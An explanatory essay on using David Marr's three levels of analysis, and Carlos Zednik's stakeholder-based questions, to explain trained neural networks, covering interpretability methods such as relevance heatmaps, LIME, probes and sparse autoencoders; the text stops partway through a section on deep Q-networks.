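# Marr's levels of analysis as a framework for explaining trained neural networks

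## What are Marr's three levels, and what is there to explain in a trained network?

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for sorting explanations of anything that processes information, such as a brain, a cash register or a computer program. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that fully understanding such a system requires an account at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that computation suits its task. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to do so. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that hold those representations and carry out those steps. Marr was writing about sight in people and animals, but philosophers and machine-learning researchers have since applied his levels to trained neural networks,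 the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers.

The makers of a neural network have a complete description of it: a file with every number that training fixed, and the exact order in which the computer multiplies and adds those numbers. They can run it on any input they like, yet they still look for an explanation of what it does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from 2023, says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but don't understand why that mathematics results in the behaviour they see. They lack this understanding even though they can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

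In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say as precisely why it chose one word over another. Anyone who looks inside the model finds what he calls "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

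### Weights, activations and training

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For an image, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel; for text, lists of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. In between come layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix (a rectangular table) of weights, usually adds a fixed number called a bias to each result, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU:

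ReLU(n) = max(0, n)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one "neuron". Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) examines an image-recognition network in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer and then applies ReLU.

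A network with one such layer between input and output is the composition

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ the biases. The function f is the network's input-output function, the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. The nonlinear step matters, because without it W₂(W₁x) is the same as (W₂W₁)x, and any number of layers would collapse into a single matrix. Language models add other operations, above all attention, through which the numbers at one place in a text draw on the numbers at other places. These too are fixed operations on weights and activations. Whoever writes down all the matrices and all the operations, in order, has a matrix-by-matrix description of the network.

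A small network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases shows what such a description contains. The rows of W₁ are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1, −1). For the inputs 5 and 3, the first matrix gives 2, 3 and −3. ReLU turns these into 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. For the inputs 3 and 5, the output is again 5. This network always returns the larger of its two inputs. Its nine weights describe it completely and are enough to run it by hand, but seeing what it computes takes a little algebra. The second and third neurons only rebuild x₂ from its positive and negative parts, so the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₂ plus the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds it. The weights don't show the network's purpose, because they would be the same whether somebody wanted the winning bid in an auction or the time of the slower of two runners.

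Nobody can do that algebra by eye for billions of weights, and size is only part of the difficulty. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents networks built by hand, in which every weight has a known function, and warns that this does not carry over to trained ones. A trained network that computes the same thing may have its neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled. The real obstacle is entanglement, where one neuron contributes to several jobs at once. Reordering neurons together with their weights only renames them, and doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones does not change what the network computes. The paper treats the H! possible orders of H hidden neurons (six for the little network above) as a fundamental limit on reading trained networks, which seems too strong.

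Developers train a network by choosing an architecture, gathering data and setting an objective, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the developers want. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then sets the weights, which nobody chooses individually. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the objective, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Amodei compares this to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener sets the conditions but does not choose the exact shape.

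The learning algorithm is therefore different from the program that the trained network runs, though people often confuse the two. Gradient descent uses the same rule to adjust the weights whether the small network is trained to output the larger of two numbers or their sum. Taking a difference and clipping it at zero are steps in the learned program, so even a perfect account of gradient descent would not include them. Similarly, saying that a language model "just predicts the next word" describes its training objective but doesn't explain how it arrives at any particular word.

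OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to zero, then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a given task. One task was to close a quoted string in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The circuit responsible, a subset of the model's components and connections, follows a procedure that nobody wrote. It encodes the type of the opening mark and copies that type to the end of the string. The circuit could still do the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed at it when the circuit's few connections were deleted. OpenAI says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

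Researchers disagree about how much of a learned program people can read. In 2023 Anthropic described a single neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and took this as a sign that individual neurons are the wrong unit to study. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread such cases. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he counted have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, includes two more skeptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that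 people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. All of these people could download every weight of Qwen3-32B, but that would not settle their disagreement.

### The cash register

Marr developed his levels after a similar disappointment. By the late 1930s physiologists could record from single nerve cells, and in the 1950s and 1960s they found some that responded to very specific things, such as a small dark disc moving in front of a frog. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow concluded that describing what each cell passes on to others, and how it responds to what it receives, is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. The equivalent for a neural network is very nearly a matrix-by-matrix description.

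Marr had shared the enthusiasm. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, as a simple and powerful memory for motor skills. He later complained that even if the theory was right, it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm. He raised a similar objection to the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why it exists or how it could be built from the outputs of earlier cells. In the closing chapter of *Vision* (1982), he agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but objected that Barlow had left out a level of analysis.

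His illustration is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, what it does is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers: (3, 4) goes to 7. That holds whether someone writes the numbers in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary. But Marr insisted that this is only half of the level. The other half is why the register adds the prices and does not, for example, multiply them. His answer lies in what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill:

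- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves a total of zero.

These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr says it is a theorem that they define addition. Strictly they are too weak. The operation that combines prices a and b into the cube root of a³ + b³ obeys all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. One more expectation repairs the argument for prices in whole pence, namely that n items at a penny each cost n pence. His point survives the repair: the reasons for adding are facts about shopping, and nobody would find them by opening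 the machine. (The philosopher Carlos Zednik later gave the "what" and the "why" a question each.)

The register needs a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it. Most registers use Arabic digits and the method taught in school, adding the rightmost column first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. This is the algorithmic level, where many choices are possible. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101, and each notation makes some facts easier to read off and others harder. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic digits, for example, and powers of two in binary. The notation also affects which algorithms are practical, and multiplication is hard to do in Roman numerals.

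A mechanical cash register, an electronic one and a child with a pencil may all carry digits in the same way, but they differ completely at the implementational level. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

### Why Marr put the computational level first

Marr conceded that algorithms and mechanisms are easier to study by experiment, but he thought the computational level mattered more, because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it. Trying to understand perception from neurons alone, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. He also used the example of the retina. By studying its wiring,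 a physiologist can learn how certain cells come to respond to a small circular patch of the visual field. Explaining why the patch is circular, and why excitation and inhibition are distributed as they are, requires the mathematics of filtering an image.

Marr also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had for too long mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of that task. As a result, they often had no way to tell whether the program would handle a particular case except by running it. He was describing hand-written programs of the 1970s, but the complaint applies at least as well to trained networks.

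Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm has to suit both the problem and the machine, but there is a wide choice at each level, and some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two of them. For example, the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that flips between two orientations as you look at it. Some network of neurons with two stable states must be involved, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the flat drawing has two equally good three-dimensional readings. Marr's own work with Tomaso Poggio on matching the images from the two eyes is an example of loose coupling. They published one algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979, after evidence from human perception had ruled out the first as the brain's method, but kept the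 same computational theory.

Pillow (2024) argues in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful* that the scheme favours the top level too much, that brains do not separate so neatly into levels, and that the number three is arbitrary.

### What each level adds

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that the two upper levels are more than convenient shorthand and are still needed once a system's full wiring diagram is known. They note that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, which differ from levels of organisation, where a whole sits above its parts, so a person does not move up Marr's levels by adding up components.

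For the computational level, Bechtel and Shagrir stress the "why", which they think most commentators have neglected. Their example is the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals that encode the velocity of the eye and sends out signals that encode its position, and the operation that leads from one to the other is integration over time:

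E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ Ė(s) ds

Here E is eye position and Ė is eye velocity. The same equation describes both what the neurons do to their signals and how a moving eyeball gets from one position to the next. This match explains why integration, rather than, say, factorising numbers, is the right thing for these neurons to compute. Part of that explanation is a fact about eyeballs, which a description of the neurons alone would leave out. The match also helped with discovery, since theorists who knew how velocity relates to position quickly inferred what the neurons must be computing.

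This is an interpretation of Marr, and Bechtel and Shagrir admit that he never explicitly discusses such structural matches. They also think he was too optimistic in supposing that the relevant facts about the environment are always easy to spot. Other readers take the computational level to specify the mathematical function and little else. Marr's cash register example supports Bechtel and Shagrir's reading, however, because his argument for why the register adds rests entirely on the customs of shopping.

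The case for the algorithmic level rests on design principles, which are patterns of organisation that give the same result in very different materials. For example, biologists have repeatedly found pairs of components that inhibit each other in the networks that regulate genes. Their models showed that, over a broad range of settings, such a pair can act as a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal has dropped much lower. This result does not depend on what the two components are. Without such principles, an investigator would have to write equations for every part of each mechanism and simulate the whole, and could then explain its behaviour only by pointing at the simulation. Someone who has all of a network's weights but can only run the network is in the same position.

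Few people dispute the need for the implementational level, and Bechtel and Shagrir spend little time on it. It identifies the parts that carry out the algorithm, and many features of a system's behaviour come from those parts. It also constrains the higher levels, since some algorithms cannot run on the available components. Constraints also run downward, since knowing what information the environment offers narrows the search for an algorithm. Once researchers find an algorithm, they can look again at the environment for the structure that makes it work.

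## How does Zednik's framework match questions to levels and to the people who ask them?

A bank that uses a neural network to assess loan applications has to explain it to several kinds of people. The teller needs to know what to type in, the applicant wants to know why the bank said no, and the engineer repairing a fault needs to know what happens between input and output. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (published online in 2019 and in a journal issue in 2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik uses Marr's levels to work out which explanation each of them should get. The paper combines a definition of opacity from the philosophy of science, a list of roles from computer science, and four questions that Zednik draws from Marr.

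### Opacity depends on the person

The definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys did not define relevance, beyond noting that it depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another considers too trivial to count. He also borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A printout of all the activations of a language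 model would pose much the same problem.

Zednik defines an epistemically relevant element as one that a given person can cite to explain some other element, or the system's output. It may be physical, such as the magnetisation of a hardware register; mathematical, such as a string of binary digits; or a reason, such as the goal that the string represents. Zednik considers all of these equally real but not equally useful to everyone. A developer can therefore know every weight and still find the system opaque, because weights are the wrong elements for many purposes. He points out that developers usually have the weights and are often the first to ask for a further explanation.

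This changes Humphreys's idea in two ways. First, Zednik seeks explanation rather than justification. Humphreys worried that no human can examine and justify every step of a simulation, and some philosophers accordingly take "relevant" to mean relevant to justifying the results. On that reading, Boge notes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, thorough testing might be enough, and nobody would need to explain the system. Second, Zednik drops the demand for all the relevant elements, which could not be met for a large network because nobody will ever follow every multiplication in it, and asks only for an appropriate set.

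### Six roles around one system

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that the question "Is this system interpretable?" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. They described six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Zednik adopted this list and gave each role a question. He also used their example of a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant.

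| Role | In the loan example | What this person needs to know | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data and receives the output | That a date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee who makes the decision | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk | Why |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors led to the refusal | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicant whose record is in the training data | Which personal information the system draws on | Why |
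| Creator | Engineer who builds or maintains the system | Which internal variables to change, and sometimes which hardware | How, where |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace to high risk | Why |

One person can hold several roles. Tomsett and colleagues point out that someone who plans a car journey on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. They could not agree whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a medical treatment. They also saw that people in different roles may want opposite things. For example, a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it.

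### Four questions about one loan

Zednik gets two questions from Marr's computational level and one from each of the other levels. He writes s_in and s_out for the system's input and output states.

- *What* does the system do? The answer specifies the input-output function f, which leads from each s_in to an s_out.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer identifies an environmental regularity f′, which relates the things in the world that the inputs and outputs stand for, and shows that f corresponds to it.
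- *How* does it do that? The answer gives the mediating states s₁, s₂, … sₙ and the transitions sᵢ → sⱼ that connect s_in with s_out.
- *Where* does this happen? The answer names the physical parts p₁, p₂, … pₘ that realise those states and carry out those transitions.

The pairing of f with f′ comes from Oron Shagrir's interpretation of Marr, which other philosophers dispute. The same f can be paired with different f′s. For example, the nine-weight network that returns the larger of two numbers has the same f whether f′ concerns auction bids or runners' times.

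In the loan system, s_in consists of values for variables such as INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS, and s_out is the value of RISK. If a given set of inputs yields a RISK of 0.794, reporting that result answers the question of what the system has done. A full answer would give the output for every possible combination of inputs. The teller needs only this kind of answer, and can pass the figure on without knowing whether it is good or bad news.

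The back-office employee has to know that 0.794 means a fairly high risk of losing money. The answer to the why-question therefore refers to what the variables represent: the applicant's actual income, age and address, and how reliably people in similar circumstances have repaid their loans. If the system has learned well, RISK is high because such people have often defaulted.

On the how-question, Zednik thinks the system probably sorts applicants into categories that combine the inputs in nonlinear ways, rather than merely adding up weighted inputs. He supposes, for illustration, that some of these categories roughly match character traits, such as "honest" or "foolhardy". The system might then class someone who was once the victim of a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky, even if a bank employee would find that applicant unremarkable. Zednik did not examine a real loan network,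 but an engineer who found a category like this in one could alter it or weaken its effect on RISK.

The where-question is often uninteresting because most systems run on standard chips, but Zednik argues that it sometimes matters. Engineers may have to choose between specialised chips, and investigators may need to recover data from a self-driving car after a fatal crash. Even the loan applicant has a reason to ask it, he argues, because personal data "in the cloud" are stored on a machine in a particular country, whose laws govern what may be done with the data.

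### Looking out instead of in

Zednik concludes that for most of the roles, explaining a system does not require opening the black box. Executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects need someone to study the environment in which the system learned or now operates. He finds support in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which on his reading may entitle applicants to know which factors counted against them, but not how the system represents those factors or calculates with them. He thinks this is right, since people's data belong to them and the data structures belong to the company. He acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether the regulation grants any right to explanation.

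His best-known example shows that studying a network's environment is not enough to determine what it has learned. In a story that is probably apocryphal, a neural network is trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but it learns to recognise the weather instead, because the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks all stood under cloud. The type of tank and the weather both fit the labels perfectly, so studying the photographs cannot show which of the two f tracks. To find out, one has to try the network on new pictures, such as friendly tanks on a cloudy day, or examine its insides. The story also shows that the environment in which a system learns can differ from the one in which people use it. Zednik allows a why-question to concern either, but the network's f matches a regularity in the first and would fail in the second.

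A smaller problem is that Zednik counts what-questions among those that can be answered by looking outside the system, although he defines them as questions about the system itself.

### Four techniques from the 2010s

Zednik used the four questions to grade techniques that were new when he wrote. One was layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces heatmaps of the parts of an input most responsible for an output. It starts at the output and works backwards, dividing the responsibility of each unit among the units that feed it. In its simplest form the rule is

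Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the responsibility of unit j, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer before, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. For an image, the process ends with a number for every pixel. When the input is a handwritten 2, the highlighted pixels look like a 2. Zednik takes this to answer both a what-question, because it shows which inputs f depends on, and a why-question, because the output is "2" on account of the image showing a 2. For the tank network he expects the heatmap to pick out the clouds.

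The nine-weight network shows how little such a map can tell us about what a network computes. For the inputs 5 and 3, the rule assigns a responsibility of 5 to the first input and 0 to the second. These scores are reasonable because the output is the first number, but a network that always copied its first input would get the same ones. Zednik has a different reservation. Heatmaps help with why-questions only if the highlighted parts look like something people recognise, and machine learning is good at finding patterns that people don't recognise.

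For such cases he suggests LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which replaces f near a particular input with a simple linear formula. For inputs near 5 and 3, the best linear formula for the nine-weight network is "the output equals the first number". This is correct whenever the first number is larger and wrong otherwise. Zednik warned in 2019 that these approximations cover a limited range of inputs and can oversimplify. Budding and Zednik (2024) criticize LIME more strongly in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, arguing that it may suggest that pointy ears made a network classify a picture as a cat, with no guarantee that the network represents pointy ears internally and uses them.

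Philosophers and computer scientists have gone further and accused such methods of inventing rationalisations. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) sets out their two complaints, that the simple model runs a very different algorithm from the original and that it sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that scientists gain real understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subject. Zednik's questions make the dispute more manageable by separating the two complaints. A difference in algorithm is a serious fault only if someone offers the simple model as an answer to a how-question. Predictions that differ from the original's are a fault even in an answer to a what-question, and how bad they are depends on how often they occur in the cases that matter.

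To answer how-questions, Zednik looks for feature-detectors. These are internal variables that respond reliably to some feature, are more or less alone in doing so, and have a significant effect on the output. His example is a 2018 study by David Bau and colleagues of networks that generate realistic pictures of scenes such as churches. They found units associated with trees. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees. Switching off the units behind unwanted textures improved the pictures. A creator can use this sort of knowledge, and on chips built specifically for neural networks it might also show where on the chip the computation happens. But this approach depends on a few units being responsible for the feature.

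Where information is spread over a whole layer, Zednik turns to diagnostic classifiers. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to evaluate nested sums such as (5-((2-3)+7)). They considered two strategies that reach the same answer by different steps. A recursive strategy would work out each bracket before using its result. A cumulative strategy would keep a running total from left to right and flip plus and minus signs as the brackets require, in effect calculating 5 − 2 + 3 − 7.

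| After reading | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

A diagnostic classifier is a second network that receives the first one's activations and is trained to output the number a given strategy would produce at that point. The classifiers' outputs fitted the cumulative strategy better. Two programs that compute the same function f can therefore produce different activations, which let Hupkes and colleagues tell the programs apart. Zednik notes two drawbacks: the investigator has to think of the candidate programs beforehand, and a classifier offers no obvious way to change what the network does.

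### Heatmaps, probes and dictionaries since then

Researchers now mostly call diagnostic classifiers probes, and the gap that Zednik saw between probes and feature-detectors became a research programme of its own. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … such that each pattern of activations a is roughly a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Nearly all the coefficients c are zero for any given input. Each direction can involve many neurons, as a distributed representation does, but researchers can still turn it up or down, as they can with Bau's tree units, and they don't need to guess in advance what it represents. In principle, this combines the advantages of Zednik's two techniques for how-questions.

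In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after finding that plain linear probes did better than dictionary features at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports. This finding removes one practical reason for using dictionaries, but it does not show whether dictionaries or probes give the better account of how the network works, because spotting harmful prompts requires only that the information is present in the activations. The commentary is therefore too quick to take it as one more sign that the whole attempt to explain networks from their internal mechanisms has failed.

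Other recent work focuses again on the network's own parts. In OpenAI's sparse models of 2025, deleting a small circuit destroyed the ability to match quotation marks, which is a kind of test Zednik would recognise. If Cammarata is right that most of the units he counted have one main function, many ordinary neurons may qualify as feature-detectors after all, though interventions would have to confirm their effect on the output.

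In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular kinds of heatmap hardly change when random numbers replace a network's trained weights, so these reveal very little about f. But in 2025 Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which also produces heatmaps, to estimate how much each component of a language model contributes to an output. Their estimates matched the effects of actual interventions much better than estimates from an older gradient-based method did. Zednik listed layer-wise relevance propagation under what and why questions, but it now helps answer how questions, which suggests that his grades apply to particular uses of a technique rather than to the technique itself.

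None of this establishes an agreed standard for a good answer to a how-question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", and that critics have questioned whether its methods are sound and its results significant.

### Why a single weight rarely explains anything

Everyone who owns a network's file can cite its weights. Zednik thinks that doing so is only rarely a useful answer to a how-question, and he gives several reasons:

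- Many networks learn high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights.
- Weights interact in nonlinear ways, so even complete knowledge of them leaves many systems unpredictable.
- There is often no way of knowing beforehand whether changing one weight will transform the system's behaviour or make no noticeable difference.

Zednik also draws an analogy with cognitive science, where researchers usually explain behaviour by describing calculations or sequences of states, and seldom by describing how individual neurons affect one another.

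The claim about prediction needs a qualification. Anyone with all the weights can predict the output for any input by running the network. What they lack is a way to predict it without running it, or to say something about a whole class of inputs at once. This was also Marr's complaint about programs that nobody could assess except by trying them. The remaining reasons do not depend on it. Nor does Zednik rule weights out altogether, since he allows that some people may want an explanation in terms of them. In the nine-weight network they serve very well. (He discusses weights under the how-question, whereas some other authors assign them to Marr's lowest level.)

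Even if weights are too fine-grained, Zednik doesn't insist that explanations use concepts people can read, like "foolhardy". Feature-detectors are informative only as far as people recognise the features, and the patterns that machine learning finds may have no name. He points out that cognitive scientists increasingly describe the brain with mathematical tools that simplify it without saying what each part represents, and that such descriptions can still support prediction and intervention. He suggests that explanations of artificial intelligence should perhaps take the same approach.

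Zednik acknowledges that while it may not matter whether laypeople understand the processes behind vision, it does matter that they know why their loan applications fail. He suggests that society might rely on experts, for example as witnesses in court, as it already does in other technical matters. That would protect applicants' rights without giving them an explanation, so it seems more like a fallback than a solution. Much of the field has kept to the more ambitious goal. Kowalska (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand.

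### Do the questions belong to the roles?

Zednik is inconsistent about which questions examiners ask. In the body of the paper, they ask why-questions, because they must find out whether the loan system discriminates by associating a foreign birthplace with high risk. In the conclusion, they are grouped with creators, who ask how-questions. This may be a slip, but an examiner could need either kind of question, depending on what they have to prove. Suppose the system has no variable for birthplace, but an intermediate state combines address and income in a way that reveals it almost perfectly. The examiner might detect the resulting pattern from outside by comparing outcomes for different groups. To show that the system reconstructs birthplace and relies on it, the examiner would have to look at the intermediate states.

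Several authors have concluded that roles are too coarse. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) proposes describing people by what they know and the contexts in which they know it, and separately by their long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. Zednik admits that two people in the same role may need different explanations because their training and background differ, but he sets the matter aside.

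Boge names Zednik among those who start from the individual stakeholder, and thinks they should go on to ask what the explanation is for. People usually want an explanation of a model as a means to something else, and he argues that this ultimate aim varies with the context of use, not the person. He cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. In medicine, then, explanations may serve to win patients' consent to the more reliable method, and in court to establish who is responsible. In science the ultimate aim is to understand the world. Zednik had allowed for this aim in another paper, *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020), which argues that scientists can use explainable AI techniques to discover what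 a trained model is a model of. This amounts to using a known f to look for an unknown f′.

Kasirzadeh (2021) raises a more fundamental objection in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*. She argues that Zednik's framework covers what people need to know but leaves out the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. If the system used gender as a feature, "because she is a woman" may be a true explanation of the rejection, but it is not one that Nora should accept. Other questions concern choices people made before the system received her CV, such as whose records to include in the training data, which of her qualities to measure, and what the algorithm should optimise. Kasirzadeh also says that Tomsett's list omits "normativity thinkers", her term for ethicists, social scientists and others who examine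 the assumptions behind a system.

Part of this fits into Zednik's scheme. He counts the training data as part of the environment, so a why-question can be about them, and an ethicist who audits a system could count as an examiner. But a why-question is still about whether f corresponds to some f′ in the world. Suppose that people born abroad have defaulted more often in the bank's records, and that the system tracks this accurately. Then the why-question has a good answer, but the bank may still be breaking the law. When Zednik's examiner asks whether an assessment came about "legitimately", the standard comes from outside the framework. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, responds to a similar worry by adding a social level to Marr's three, for explanations that justify using a model in a particular setting.

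Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the usual divide-and-conquer approach, which explains systems piecemeal, fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They hold that society needs this understanding if such systems are to be safe. A teller, an applicant and a regulator could each receive a satisfactory answer without anyone knowing how the answers fit together.

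In later work, Budding and Zednik ask what would make a system trustworthy, and no longer sort explanations mainly by who asks for them. They argue that people must be able both to predict the system's behaviour and to intervene on it. A bank, for example, has to predict whether its credit scoring will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker has to know what to change when a vision system misses cyclists. In their view, LIME helps people predict behaviour but not intervene on it, while studies of single units allow some intervention but don't help people predict how the whole system will behave. They recommend algorithmic-level models that must fit both the system's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour.

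Budding and Zednik's main example is the induction head, a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. When researchers disabled these heads, the models became much worse at learning from examples in the text. Budding and Zednik also see promise in causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a simple model and on the network have matching effects. They leave open whether either approach will work for very large models, and whether many behaviours have a well-defined location inside the network.

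## Why do other frameworks put the same weights at different levels?

Zednik puts a trained network's intermediate states at the algorithmic level and the chips that run it at the implementational level. Other researchers who apply Marr's levels to machine learning assign these to different levels, partly because they want to use the levels for different purposes.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) was written to improve arguments between researchers, such as disputes over whether deep learning can ever count as "symbolic". Hamrick and Mohamed thought these disputes went round in circles because the participants had different things in mind. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) responds to critics who doubt that studying the insides of networks produces real insight,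 and uses the levels to set out what a complete explanation should contain. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses them to sort interpretability research by what it studies. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is about which methods from psychology and neuroscience might work on language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), an introductory chapter, uses the levels to explain what is still puzzling about such models.

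| Proposal | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, for a game-playing agent | Getting as much reward as possible | The learning rule | Network architecture, training settings | Clearer debates about methods |
| Vilas and colleagues | A capacity, such as recalling facts | Steps that produce the answer, with a separate level below for basic operations | Parts of the network that carry out those operations | Complete explanations of trained networks |
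| Davies and Khakzar | The transformation the system should perform | What activations represent, and the operations on them | The physical or software medium | Sorting interpretability research |
| Ku and colleagues | The training objective and the ideal solution | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | Artificial neurons and circuits | Borrowing methods from cognitive science |
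| Keller and Eisenmann | The learning objective | A series of matrix multiplications | Logic gates | Introducing the black-box problem |

Different frameworks can place the same research at different levels. Vilas and colleagues illustrate an algorithmic description by adapting work by Chughtai and colleagues on how language models recall facts, but Ku and colleagues discuss that work under the implementational level. Ku and colleagues also put induction heads at the implementational level, although Budding and Zednik chose them as their main example of an algorithmic-level model. Davies and Khakzar treat the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn as being about representations, while Ku and colleagues treat them as being about implementation.

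Most of these differences come from three choices: whether the system is the learner or the trained network, which task it performs, and whether its physical parts are the network's own units and weights or the chips that run it.

### The learner or the trained network

Hamrick and Mohamed take as their main example the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. The Bellman equation expresses this goal:

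Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as possible. Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E averages over chance, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

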